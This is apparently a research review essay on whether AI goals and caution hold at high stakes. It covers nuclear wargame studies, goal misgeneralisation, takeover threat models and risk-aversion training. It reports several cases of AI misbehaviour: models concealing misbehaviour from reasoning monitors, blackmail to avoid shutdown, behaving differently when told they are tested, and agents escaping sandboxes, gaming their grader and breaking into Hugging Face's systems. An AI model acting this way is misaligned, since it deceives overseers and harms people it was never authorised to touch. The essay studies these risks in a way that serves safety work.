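No one tells a national leader in a crisis how much worse one mistake would be than another, so a model playing that role has to judge this itself. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose simultaneously from 30 options, which were described only in words and ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

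In every game, at least one side signalled that it was considering nuclear weapons, and in 95 per cent both sides did. At least one side reached what Payne calls tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets, in 95 per cent of the games, and at least one reached the level of threatening the enemy's cities in 76 per cent. The figure for tactical use may be slightly too high, because it counts every action ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike, and two of those actions are threats.

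Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides when it played against itself. The table shows the share of those sides that reached each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat to cities | Full-scale nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini chose full-scale nuclear war deliberately, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice because random accidents in the simulation made its lesser nuclear actions more extreme than it intended.

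No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the positions held before the crisis, which they chose 45 times, about 7 per cent of choices.

GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on the scenario. In games without a deadline, it reached tactical nuclear use on one of the six sides it played and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, it reached that level on all eight sides and won six of the eight games. Payne suggests that training had made it less likely to escalate, and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this effect. But the deadline games also had different stories. In one, the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation" and success required decisive nuclear action. In another, "all options must be considered" when the alternative was the nation's destruction. Payne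 acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the scenario.

The scoring also rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A nuclear exchange reduced both sides' forces, but the score didn't count civilian deaths. The models couldn't see the numbers behind the options, but they could see who was gaining territory and could have learned that escalating gained more of it.

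The games therefore can't show whether the models gave too little weight to the destruction or simply pursued the simulation's goal of winning. They do offer evidence on a third possibility, that the models misjudged what was likely. The models' predictions were often close, but GPT-5.2 tended to expect opponents to be milder than they were. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent took a milder action only 25 per cent of the time. In several deadline games, a model described the danger of a nuclear attack but still predicted restraint just before the attack came.

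### One choice or a whole game

Models choose nuclear options much less often when they answer a single question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 76 crisis scenarios written by experts in international relations. Each model had to advise a nuclear-armed state to do nothing, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended a nuclear strike most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers.

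The difference from Payne's 95 per cent is smaller than it looks, because a game contains many choices. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so the two sides made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 8 per cent chance of being nuclear, 92 per cent of games would contain at least one nuclear choice. At 1.9 per cent, 45 per cent of games would. Choices in a real or simulated crisis are not independent, since one side's escalation provokes the other, but the calculation shows how a choice that is rare in any single answer can become likely over a long crisis.

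The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, shuffling the order of the options, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. This may reflect a stereotype or real differences in the country's position, and the benchmark has no correct answers that could show which. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a nuclear strike made three of the models more likely to choose nuclear options.

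### How people play the same game

Whether the models are too aggressive depends partly on what people would do. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, playing in 48 teams, with three OpenAI models that simulated such teams. The game simulated a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, with 21 possible actions and no nuclear options.

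The models' choices broadly agreed with the experts'. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9. The models were more likely than the experts to order troops to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let an AI weapon select targets. The simulated teams behaved much the same whether the players were described as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, so the models poorly represented the range of people who might make these decisions.

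The president in the game told players to protect American service members first, then the ships, and then to avoid escalation. Adding these priorities made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels, and made GPT-4 and GPT-4o less likely to hold fire. This may be a reasonable response to an order that puts avoiding escalation last. Ranked priorities leave room for interpretation that a number for how much worse one error is than another does not. All three models are now old, so these results are weak evidence of how current models compare with people.

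In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (2026), Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both use wargames to study nuclear crises, criticise how many people have interpreted Payne's results. They call it a "category error" to treat games between language models as wargames, because wargames are meant to study human judgement. Games between models provide evidence about models, which they note is also Payne's view.

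They are not surprised that the models escalated. The classic texts on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. Officials' private doubts rarely reach the public record, and much less has been written on how to back down or accept defeat. A model trained on this material could learn that leaders in a crisis escalate, just as a model trained on hospital records could learn that asthma is protective, because both sets of records leave out what matters most for the decision.

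This explanation is plausible but untested. It would better explain why no model made concessions in Payne's games than why the models differed from one another, since they presumably learned from much of the same literature. Testing it would require training otherwise identical models on different amounts of writing about restraint.

### A sentence about being tested

A decision rule that a model had firmly learned would give the same answer to the same facts, whether or not the model was told it was being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, checked this with 20 models from 13 developers, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Each model played a leader deciding whether to start a full-scale war to change another government's policy, and rated its willingness from 0 to 100. The leader was given forecasts of five factors, each described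 as high or low: the chance of success, support at home, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Every model rated all 32 combinations ten times, then did so again with one sentence added at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values".

That sentence cut average willingness to start the war from 20.72 to 7.29. The average fell for all 20 models, by 5 to 27 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest fall, from 26.83 to almost zero.

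The sentence also changed which fact had the largest effect on the models' answers. Without it, that fact was the chance of success for 17 models and civilian victims for the other three. With it, civilian victims had the largest effect for 12 of the 20 models.

The main change was that support at home and the chance of success mattered less. After adjusting for the narrower range of scores, the effect of civilian victims rose only slightly, and the increase could be due to chance. The effects of military victims and economic cost shrank. Chupilkin describes this as suppressing the reasons for war rather than paying more attention to all its costs.

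The added sentence tells a model that it is being tested, but it also names human values as the standard, which a model could treat as an instruction. Chupilkin notes that the design can't separate these two effects. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the models were trying to deceive anyone. In either case, a developer whose safety tests all included the sentence would underestimate how willing these models are to start a war without it.

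### Different stakes, same rule

In the studies of triage and war, the stakes should partly determine the decision, but in other situations they should make no difference. In *ContextAdapt*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026) tested 12 models on rules about honesty, confidentiality and autonomy in medicine, law, finance and national security, taken from 24 professional and regulatory documents. In one experiment, they wrote low-stakes and high-stakes versions of the same situation without changing whether an exception applied, so the same rule covered both. A panel of three language models judged whether each answer followed the rule.

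The models followed the rules 93.7 per cent of the time when the stakes were high and 83.4 per cent when they were low. The medical results suggest that high stakes made the models more inclined to disclose information, rather than more careful in general. Doctors have a duty to be open with patients even about minor matters. Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model, followed this duty every time when the stakes were high but only 8.8 per cent of the time when they were low. When the rule was to keep medical information private, 10 of the 12 models did worse at high stakes, and Gemma 3 27B's score fell from 92.5 to 30 per cent.

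Both patterns fit a simple heuristic of disclosing more when the situation seems more serious. This heuristic works when the rule requires disclosure but fails when it requires silence. A model's average score therefore depends on how many questions of each kind the benchmark contains, and a model that scores well on one kind of serious case may fail on the other.

The overall gap between high and low stakes was similar with each of the three judges, ranging from 9.2 to 11.3 points. But the largest gap for any category, 78 points on keeping institutional secrets in national security, disappeared when GPT-5.6 Luna was the only judge. No doctor, lawyer or other professional checked the scenarios, and many of the models are small or old.

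### From written scenarios to real decisions

A health chatbot's real job is close to the test. A person describes their symptoms, the model replies in text, and the person may act on the reply. The main difference is in the description. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that the test cases contain details such as exact durations and the number of inhaler doses, so whoever wrote them had already done much of the triage. Real patients leave out important facts and stress irrelevant ones, but a chatbot can also ask them questions. The error rate in real use could therefore be higher or lower than in the test. Doctors could measure the difference by comparing a chatbot's advice in real conversations with what later happened to the patients.

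The war scenarios are much further from likely use than the medical ones. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Models are more likely to influence those decisions by summarising intelligence or listing options than to make them. In the tests, someone has already chosen the facts and written the options, though that work may be the hardest part of handling an unprecedented crisis.

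Models may also behave differently because the scenario is a game. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer when researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. In that game, only one side has nuclear weapons, and launching them wins outright. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than when they reasoned in English about the same situation.

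For these reasons, the percentages in such studies are poor estimates of how often a model would recommend a strike in a real crisis. Comparisons that change only one thing are more reliable. When a single sentence or a change of language alters a model's choice about war, the model is not weighing the consequences consistently, and real requests will vary in wording at least as much. The triage results are more encouraging because they show that a capable model can follow a stated cost ratio.

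Researchers could test the military risk more directly by giving human planners a model's advice and measuring whether their decisions change, much as the child-abuse hotline study did with risk scores.

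## Do goals and caution learned at low stakes hold when the stakes are high?

A hospital can tell a capable language model how much worse a missed emergency is than a wasted trip, and the model will adjust its threshold, but only if it is trying to do what the hospital asks. A system with the wrong goal could estimate every probability correctly, understand the instruction and still ignore it if that served its goal better. This might not show in ordinary use, because many different goals lead to the same behaviour when little is at stake.

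### The coin at the end of the level

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues published some of the first clear examples of goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. One came from CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over pits, dodges monsters and earns a reward for touching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the trained agent still avoided the pits and monsters, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Its skills had carried over, but it behaved as if its goal were to reach the end of the level rather than the coin.

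"Get the coin" and "reach the end" earned the same reward on every training level. If the coin were off the agent's route in some fraction of levels, an agent that headed for the end would lose that fraction of the possible reward, and training would act to reduce the loss. Without any such levels, training has no loss to correct, and the network may learn whichever goal is easier to pick up. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in as few as 2 per cent of training levels made the failure much less common.

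Better skills don't solve the problem, because running and jumping well helps equally with getting the coin and reaching the end of the level. A more capable agent would reach the end of harder levels. A very capable one might work out that its designers wanted the coin, but training rewards behavior, so an agent that knew this and still preferred the end would have received the same reward.

KataGo's trouble with rings of stones was in one respect easier to correct than a wrong goal. The program lost games because of it, so training on those positions pushed it toward better play. Training can't correct a wrong goal in this way until a case arises in which the wrong goal and the intended one lead to different actions. Researchers can easily create such cases in CoinRun. But if the two goals lead to different actions only when an AI has a real chance to do enormous harm, nobody can safely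 stage the case.

### Why some researchers expect the worst

*AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that this problem will probably be fatal if people build AI far more capable than themselves. Yudkowsky sets a low bar for success, counting an AI as aligned if it can do something very powerful without killing nearly everyone.

The argument is that developers can't let a dangerous AI try lethal actions and then penalise it for them, so they have to train it while it is too weak or too confined to do much damage. Its good behaviour then has to survive a large distribution shift, because a more capable AI has new options and new ways of thinking about them. It can seriously consider overpowering its makers only when it expects to succeed, and if alignment fails at that point, nobody is left to learn from the mistake. Yudkowsky calls this the "first critical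 try", and thinks people could solve alignment within a century if they had unlimited attempts.

Yudkowsky also expects abilities to carry over further than goals. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions. There is roughly one right answer to how the world works, so corrections in many different situations lead towards it. But many different goals are consistent with good behaviour in training, and training does not correct a goal that already gets the highest score. His main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet when human abilities grew rapidly, people used them to reach the Moon and to invent contraception.

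Nate Soares, also of MIRI, made a similar prediction in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expected that an AI's abilities would at some point start working far outside its training, and that its alignment would then prove shallow. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky restated the case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that training gives AIs a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce well-rewarded behaviour.

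The contrast between beliefs and goals fits CoinRun well, because an agent that misjudged a jump fell into a pit and lost its reward, while an agent that headed for the end of the level lost nothing. Evolution is weaker evidence because it is a single case and a very different process from training a neural network.

Yudkowsky also expected some problems to appear only in superintelligent systems, including an AI that behaves well to deceive its developers. Something close to this has already appeared in weaker systems. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the models kept misbehaving but learned to hide it. This supports Yudkowsky's view that training can teach concealment, but it also means researchers can study concealment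 before it becomes catastrophic.

### What makes a try critical?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined Yudkowsky's phrase in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). In a sense, a first sip from a bottle of water is a critical try, since anyone who wrongly assumes it isn't poisoned won't get to learn from the mistake. Nobody worries, because poison is so unlikely. The lack of a second chance is alarming only if failure is also reasonably likely. People have also succeeded at some very hard things on the first attempt, such as landing on the Moon, by practising on safer problems that were similar enough. The disagreement is therefore about whether developers can learn enough about dangerous AI systems from safer ones.

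Carlsmith also questions whether a critical try has to happen. In the usual story, a single AI becomes able to take over the world, and the outcome then depends on its motives. He thinks people may be able to prevent this by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any one system. It is harder to prevent a situation in which many AIs could take over together, because people will probably rely on some powerful AIs to keep others in check. People might also be unable to recover if several AIs seized power within a short time without cooperating, perhaps during a war.

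How reliable alignment needs to be depends on how many AI systems would have to fail for a takeover to happen. If one AI could easily take over, a single bad choice would be enough for disaster. If takeover required many systems to fail at about the same time, people could survive some failures and learn from them. But copies of one model share their training, so a situation that causes one copy to fail could cause thousands to fail together.

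### From safe situations to dangerous ones

In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith describes the central difficulty as "generalization without room for mistakes". A dangerous input, in his terms, is a situation in which an AI has a real chance of taking power from humanity if it tries. Developers can train and test only on safe inputs, but they need good behaviour on both. He breaks the task into four steps, which *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) lists as follows:

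1. Get the AI to follow instructions on safe inputs, and check accurately that it does.
2. Make sure that it isn't behaving well only to mislead its developers.
3. Study how its behaviour carries over between safe inputs until developers can justifiably predict what it will do on the dangerous ones it will meet.
4. Give it instructions that rule out seizing power.

Carlsmith considers the last step comparatively easy, since taking over the world would violate almost any sensible instruction. He worries most about the second step. An AI that wanted power and understood its situation would behave well until it had a good chance of success, so developers could learn very little from its clean record. They could test it with a fake opportunity, but a smarter AI might recognise the test. In the war scenarios described earlier, a single sentence about being tested cut models' average willingness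 to attack by about two-thirds, so behaviour in an obvious test can be a poor predictor of behaviour elsewhere.

If an AI isn't trying to mislead anyone, the third step becomes more like an ordinary problem of distribution shift. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that has never met a fan of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. Its developers have trained it not to press a button that would give it more computing power, even when that would help with its task. They can keep fans of some other teams out of training, then test whether the AI still avoids pressing the button with them. If it does, there is little reason to expect it to behave differently with Dolphins fans.

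The example also shows a limit of this evidence. Dolphins fans differ from other fans in ways unrelated to the button, whereas a dangerous input differs from every safe one in exactly the respect that matters. Carlsmith accepts that some important effects of power may have no safe equivalent. He suggests that developers at least take one step at a time, increasing an AI's abilities while it still has no dangerous options and testing it again before giving it more freedom. Each generation of AI could also help make the next one safe, so no single system would have to stay aligned through the whole rise to superintelligence. Christiano's argument about self-improvement relied on a similar chain of small steps.

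Keeping inputs safe is difficult because developers can misjudge which options a test makes available, as an episode in the summer of 2026 shows. OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents cybersecurity tasks in separate, supposedly isolated environments. Brennan and colleagues recount that the agents found an internal software registry they could all reach, turned it into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in breaking into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Much of their activity was aimed at understanding or fooling the system that graded them, but the episode doesn't establish what goals the agents had.

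### Do values carry over further than abilities?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued the reverse of Yudkowsky's claim in *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities* (2024). Millidge reasoned that judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about. Most people can tell that a cure for cancer would be good, even though hardly anyone can find one. Language models are also trained on a great deal of text about what people value, so they can learn to recognise good outcomes in areas where they can't yet achieve them.

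Carlsmith argues that natural selection could not have given early humans the goal of maximising genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. A language model learns what honesty and helpfulness mean early in training, so those concepts are at least available when later training shapes its goals.

But a model may understand a value without acting on it. An AI could predict exactly what people would call honest and use that knowledge to deceive them. Millidge's argument gives good reason to expect an AI's knowledge of human values to carry over to new situations, but less reason to expect that knowledge to control what the AI does, which was the part that failed in CoinRun.

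How accurate an AI's values need to be also depends on how it uses them. Carlsmith distinguishes recognising a cat in an unfamiliar photograph from creating the most cat-like image possible. A slightly wrong idea of a cat is usually good enough for the first task, but the second would exaggerate any flaw in it. In his view, developers should build an AI that follows instructions and rejects any action that would take power from people, rather than one that reshapes the world according to its own values. He sees following instructions and rejecting such actions as closer to recognising a cat.

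This comparison is a fair answer to the claim that an AI's motives must be exactly right, but it makes the task look easier than it may be. A photograph of a cat doesn't change in response to the system that classifies it, whereas an AI with a strong goal searches for plans that its own rules allow. Suppose its rules wrongly permit 1 harmful plan in 1,000. If it considers 10 independent harmful plans that would serve its goal, the chance that its rules permit at least one is about 1 per cent. With 1,000 such plans the chance is 63 per cent, and with 10,000 the rules almost certainly permit at least one. A more capable AI can think of more plans, so the same flaw in its rules becomes more dangerous.

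Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he published the essay, takes this problem seriously. His answer relies partly on limits outside the AI, such as security and monitoring, which reduce the number of harmful plans that would work. He also criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for moving too quickly from "its motives are strange" to "it will seize power". A strange motive leads to strange behaviour in some situations, but perhaps not in any dangerous situation the AI will face.

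### Training on gambles of up to $100

Even an AI with the wrong goals might hold back from rebelling if it disliked risk. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill proposed in 2026 that developers train AIs to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power, meaning that each extra unit is worth less to the AI than the one before. Such an AI would tend to prefer a likely but modest payment for cooperating with people to a small chance of seizing everything. This training would help much less if a takeover were almost certain to succeed, because rebelling would then carry little risk.

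An AI that is hard to deceive might ignore gambles for pretend money, so developers may have to train it with real money, which they can afford only in small sums. The caution it learns then has to extend to much larger prizes. Even in theory, small gambles do not settle whether that caution will extend, because agents that value money differently can make the same choices. Given a choice between $50 for certain and a 60 per cent chance of $100, an agent that values x dollars at √x takes the $50 (7.07 against 6), and so does one that values them at 1 − e^(−x/100) (0.39 against 0.38).

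If both agents must choose between an 80 per cent chance of $10 billion and a 50 per cent chance of $10^70, the first takes the riskier option because the square root of 10^70 is still enormous. The second takes the safer one (0.8 against 0.5) because no prize is worth more than 1 to it. Even a complete record of an agent's choices up to $100 would show only how it values money up to $100.

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, tested whether risk aversion learned at low stakes holds at high stakes. They trained language models on gambles with prizes of up to $100 and checked progress on prizes of up to $1 million. They then tested the models on prizes of up to $10 million and on astronomical ones, up to 98 orders of magnitude larger than those in training. In the astronomical gambles, a model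 could cooperate with people for a better chance of a smaller prize or rebel for a smaller chance of a vastly larger one. The prompt explained that the sums stood for quantities of resources, because models otherwise produced objections that the sums were far larger than the world economy.

Before training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, chose to cooperate in about 2 per cent of the astronomical gambles. The researchers compared four ways of making it more cautious:

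- Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, raised the rate to about 70 per cent.
- A method called tie training also raised it to about 70 per cent.
- Direct preference optimisation, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, raised it to 52 per cent.
- Activation steering, which adjusts the model's internal numbers as it runs and leaves its weights alone, raised it to 39 per cent.

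Smaller and larger Qwen models showed similar effects, as did models from Google and Meta. The training didn't significantly reduce scores on a test of general knowledge. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to score answers, and it scored suitably cautious reasoning higher than reckless or overcautious reasoning 99.6 per cent of the time. The gap between this result and the result for producing answers fits Millidge's point that judging is easier than doing.

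The caution also partly carried over to gambles about computing time, lives saved and a user's money. This is good evidence that the models learned something broader than a rule about dollar prizes, but the broader caution could be a drawback in practice. A rescue service might want the plan that saves the most lives on average, and an AI that had become risk-averse about lives could recommend one that saves fewer.

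Zhang and colleagues call the results encouraging but insufficient. Even the best models rebelled in nearly a third of the astronomical gambles. If an AI faced five such choices, with an independent 70 per cent chance of cooperating each time, it would cooperate in all five only 17 per cent of the time. Real choices wouldn't be independent, but that may not help. A model that always cooperates in 70 per cent of situations and never in the others will rebel the first time it meets one of the others.

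It is also unclear how well choices between imaginary prizes predict choices between real ones. Qwen3-8B gained nothing by picking the larger prize, and its original 2 per cent may reflect a habit of calculating expected values more than any desire for resources. Training could have replaced one method of calculation with another. If so, the new method might carry over to larger numbers because the arithmetic is the same. But that would reveal little about an AI that wanted resources and could take them. An experiment that made small real payments to a more capable agent would be a better test, although it couldn't include the stakes that matter most.

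### Rules under temptation

Risk aversion changes how much an AI values a large prize. Another approach is to give it a rule that no prize should override. Brennan and colleagues use a mathematical model to study what kind of rule survives. An agent has a task to complete and a rule of conduct to obey, and in some situations it can't do both. They compare an agent that weighs the two by a fixed formula with one that learns from experience which choice people reward.

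The fixed formula adds up the value of the task and the importance of the rule, each with its own weight, and turns the result into a probability. A simple version is

P(break the rule) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − s)),

where s is the value of completing the task and b is the weight of the rule. If b is 10, the agent breaks the rule 0.7 per cent of the time when s is 5, half the time when s is 10, and 99.3 per cent of the time when s is 15. A larger b only moves the point at which the agent gives in. Tests at low stakes could show almost perfect obedience, and the agent would still break the rule at high enough stakes, even in situations where people never reward breaking it.

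The learning agent counts how often people rewarded each choice in each kind of situation, and makes its own choices in the same proportions. The calculation doesn't include the value of the task, so a bigger temptation has no effect unless people have rewarded giving in to it. Brennan and colleagues call this process socialization when people supply the rewards.

They derive this policy from a model of selection, in which an agent has many copies, all facing the same choice. In each generation, the copies that made the rewarded choice multiply and the others disappear. Suppose the environment rewards completing the task in a fraction p of generations, and a share x of the copies completes it. The long-run growth rate then depends on

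p log x + (1 − p) log(1 − x).

This is log loss with the sign reversed, so growth is fastest when x equals p, just as a forecaster does best by stating the true probability. If the environment rewards the task 80 per cent of the time, the best mix is to complete the task 80 per cent of the time and obey the rule the other 20 per cent. A single copy following that mix succeeds 68 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for one that always completes the task. But if every copy always completed the task, they would all disappear the first time the environment rewarded obeying the rule.

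The learning agent can also lose what it has learned. Suppose it starts as if it had seen one reward for each choice, and then sees people reward obeying the rule 1,000 times. It will break the rule about 0.1 per cent of the time. If developers then train it in an environment that rewards only finished tasks, it will break the rule half the time after another 1,000 rewards. After only 10, it will break the rule eleven times as often as before. An agent that remembers only its last 100 cases would lose everything it had learned about the rule after 100 such rewards.

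Even a 0.1 per cent rate of violations may be too high, because it gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one violation over 1,000 decisions. Brennan and colleagues conclude that when a single violation could end an AI's use, an absolute prohibition can be better, although it can have bad results if the rule turns out to be wrong. Carlsmith is more doubtful. An AI with an unlimited aversion to lying might become obsessed with avoiding any small chance of saying something false, and he also thinks that lying is sometimes right when enough is at stake. He would give the rule a large but limited weight. The danger, as the fixed formula shows, is that a large enough prize will outweigh the rule.

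The learning agent avoids this problem in familiar kinds of situation, but in an unprecedented one its choices have never been rewarded or punished, so it has to rely on past cases that it treats as similar. If it groups cases by the type of rule and ignores the size of the prize, the restraint it learned at low stakes will carry over, but it would also obey a minor confidentiality rule when breaking it would save a life. If it treats an enormous prize as a new kind of case, it has only its starting assumptions. The result for fixed weights is more general because it doesn't depend on how the agent groups its experience. Brennan and colleagues tested their ideas on small neural networks, and say that the experiments don't establish that deployed language models work the same way.

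### Teaching the reasons

Developers can also try to choose training examples whose lessons carry over to more situations. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of preventing such behavior in older Claude models.

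The most obvious method was to train on examples that resembled the test, with good behaviour as the answer. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* (2026), this reduced the rate of blackmail only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the answers also included the model's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to 3 per cent. The situations were the same both times, so the further drop came from the reasoning.

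The researchers then trained a model on data less like the test, conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. The AI had no power and wasn't under threat, yet the training cut the model's own misbehaviour in the fictional dilemmas to nearly zero. Clauday reports that 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice did as much good as 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test.

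The more important difference was in separate audits of the model's behaviour. Training on cases like the test improved test scores but not audit results, while the model trained on advice did better on both. Anthropic had seen the same problem in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on artificial temptations. *Teaching Claude Why* reports that it almost never resorted to blackmail, but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models in situations far from its training. Those models differ in other ways too, so the controlled experiments are stronger evidence about the training method.

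Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the advice works because it teaches ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. They then trained on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why, and on stories about AIs that behave well. Together, these cut misbehaviour in the fictional dilemmas to less than a third of its earlier level. The explanation fits the CoinRun result. A model that has learned what to do in only one kind of scene could be following many different rules, and advice that covers varied problems and gives reasons excludes more of them.

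Unlike the risk-aversion study, the experiments with advice tested whether what a model learned from giving advice carried over to acting under threat. But all the dilemmas were fictional, and a model may behave better in a dilemma it recognises as fictional than in a real one. Researchers could find out more by training a model on reasons for some kinds of decision and testing it on other kinds, with the tests disguised as ordinary work that has small but real consequences.

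## Can dangerous rare failures be found or prevented before they happen?

Tests disguised as ordinary work would reveal more about a model's goals than obvious tests, but they can only catch failures that happen during testing. If a model fails once in 100,000 tasks, a thousand such tests will almost certainly find no failures.

### What a clean record allows

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use, independently of its other uses. The chance of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about

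3 / n.

After n trials without a failure, a developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Ten thousand clean trials still allow a rate of about 0.03 per cent, or 300 failures in a million uses. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million clean trials, and even that rate may be too high. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with that failure rate and a million queries a day would produce about one harmful answer a day.

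The 3/n limit is a cautious upper bound, and the best guess may be much lower. Someone who started by treating all failure rates as equally likely, as in the coin example, would estimate a 1 in 10,002 chance of failure on the next use. But that estimate depends on the starting assumption, which few people would choose for a reactor or a weapon.

Similar trials provide less evidence about a system's error rate than the same number of independent trials. ChatGPT Health made no errors in 128 responses to textbook emergencies. If the trials were independent, that would put its error rate on such emergencies below about 2.3 per cent. But the responses came from 16 versions of each of eight cases. If the system gets either every version of a case right or every version wrong, there were effectively only eight trials, and the upper limit rises to 31 per cent.

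The calculation also assumes that the model will be used under conditions similar to the tests. It does not account for a new kind of case, an attacker, or a model that answers differently when told it is being tested.

Developers can also miss failures by asking each question only once, because language models choose their words partly at random. Angell and colleagues gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, such as one for a deceptive email to get someone's banking details, without using tricks to get around the models' safety training. When each model gave its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6 per cent of the requests and Olmo-3-7B to 0.3 per cent. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, Llama had responded harmfully at least once to 74 per cent of the requests and Olmo to 18 per cent.

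An AI judge decided which answers were harmful. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to most requests. This judge flagged no answers to about four-fifths of the requests to Olmo, so its false-alarm rate must be below one in 10,000, at least for Olmo's answers.

### Learning with catastrophes

Testing only measures failures, but a system might also be trained to avoid the worst ones. Paul Christiano described how in 2016, in a framework he called learning with catastrophes. He defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once.

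An agent goes through a series of episodes, each of which produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of what the agent observed and did. During training, developers can show any transcript to an oracle, such as a human reviewer, who labels it as catastrophic or not. The oracle should label a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision in a situation that people could fairly expect it to handle. A doctor whose patient dies of an untreatable injury has not caused a catastrophe in this sense. If the oracle judged outcomes alone, no policy could be safe, because some environments produce a terrible outcome whatever the agent does.

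The oracle can also label invented transcripts, so training can begin before the agent is put to real use. In real use there is no time to consult the oracle, and a single catastrophe counts as complete failure. In the online version of the problem, the agent learns while it acts, so every real episode risks a catastrophe. In the batch version, the agent first trains on a large set of episodes in which catastrophes carry no penalty, and only its later behaviour counts. The measures of success in both versions are the probability of a catastrophe and the reward the agent earns if there isn't one.

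Reinforcement learning usually aims to do as well as the best policy in some class. Christiano's slightly weaker goal is to do as well as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision, assuming such a policy exists. The goal doesn't specify how to weigh catastrophes against ordinary reward, because no amount of ordinary reward makes up for a catastrophe.

Before each real episode, a developer with unlimited use of the oracle could run the agent in every possible environment, add any catastrophic transcript to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeat until none were left. A competent learner would eventually stop failing. But an episode with just 100 yes-or-no observations has about 10^30 possible observation sequences, far too many to try.

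*Adversarial training* replaces this exhaustive search with an adversary, a person or program that looks for situations in which the agent fails, and the agent trains on whatever the adversary finds. After the adversary has failed some number of times in a row, the agent runs a real episode, in the hope that real situations won't cause a catastrophe that the adversary couldn't. The 3/n limit applies here too, because 1,000 failed attacks show only that this adversary's success rate is probably below 0.3 per cent.

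A human reviewer may also be an unreliable oracle, because a very capable system might propose a harmful plan that looks harmless. Christiano suggested using as the oracle a team of people and AI systems that together are more competent than the system in training, but developers would then need some reason to trust that team.

### A filter for violent stories

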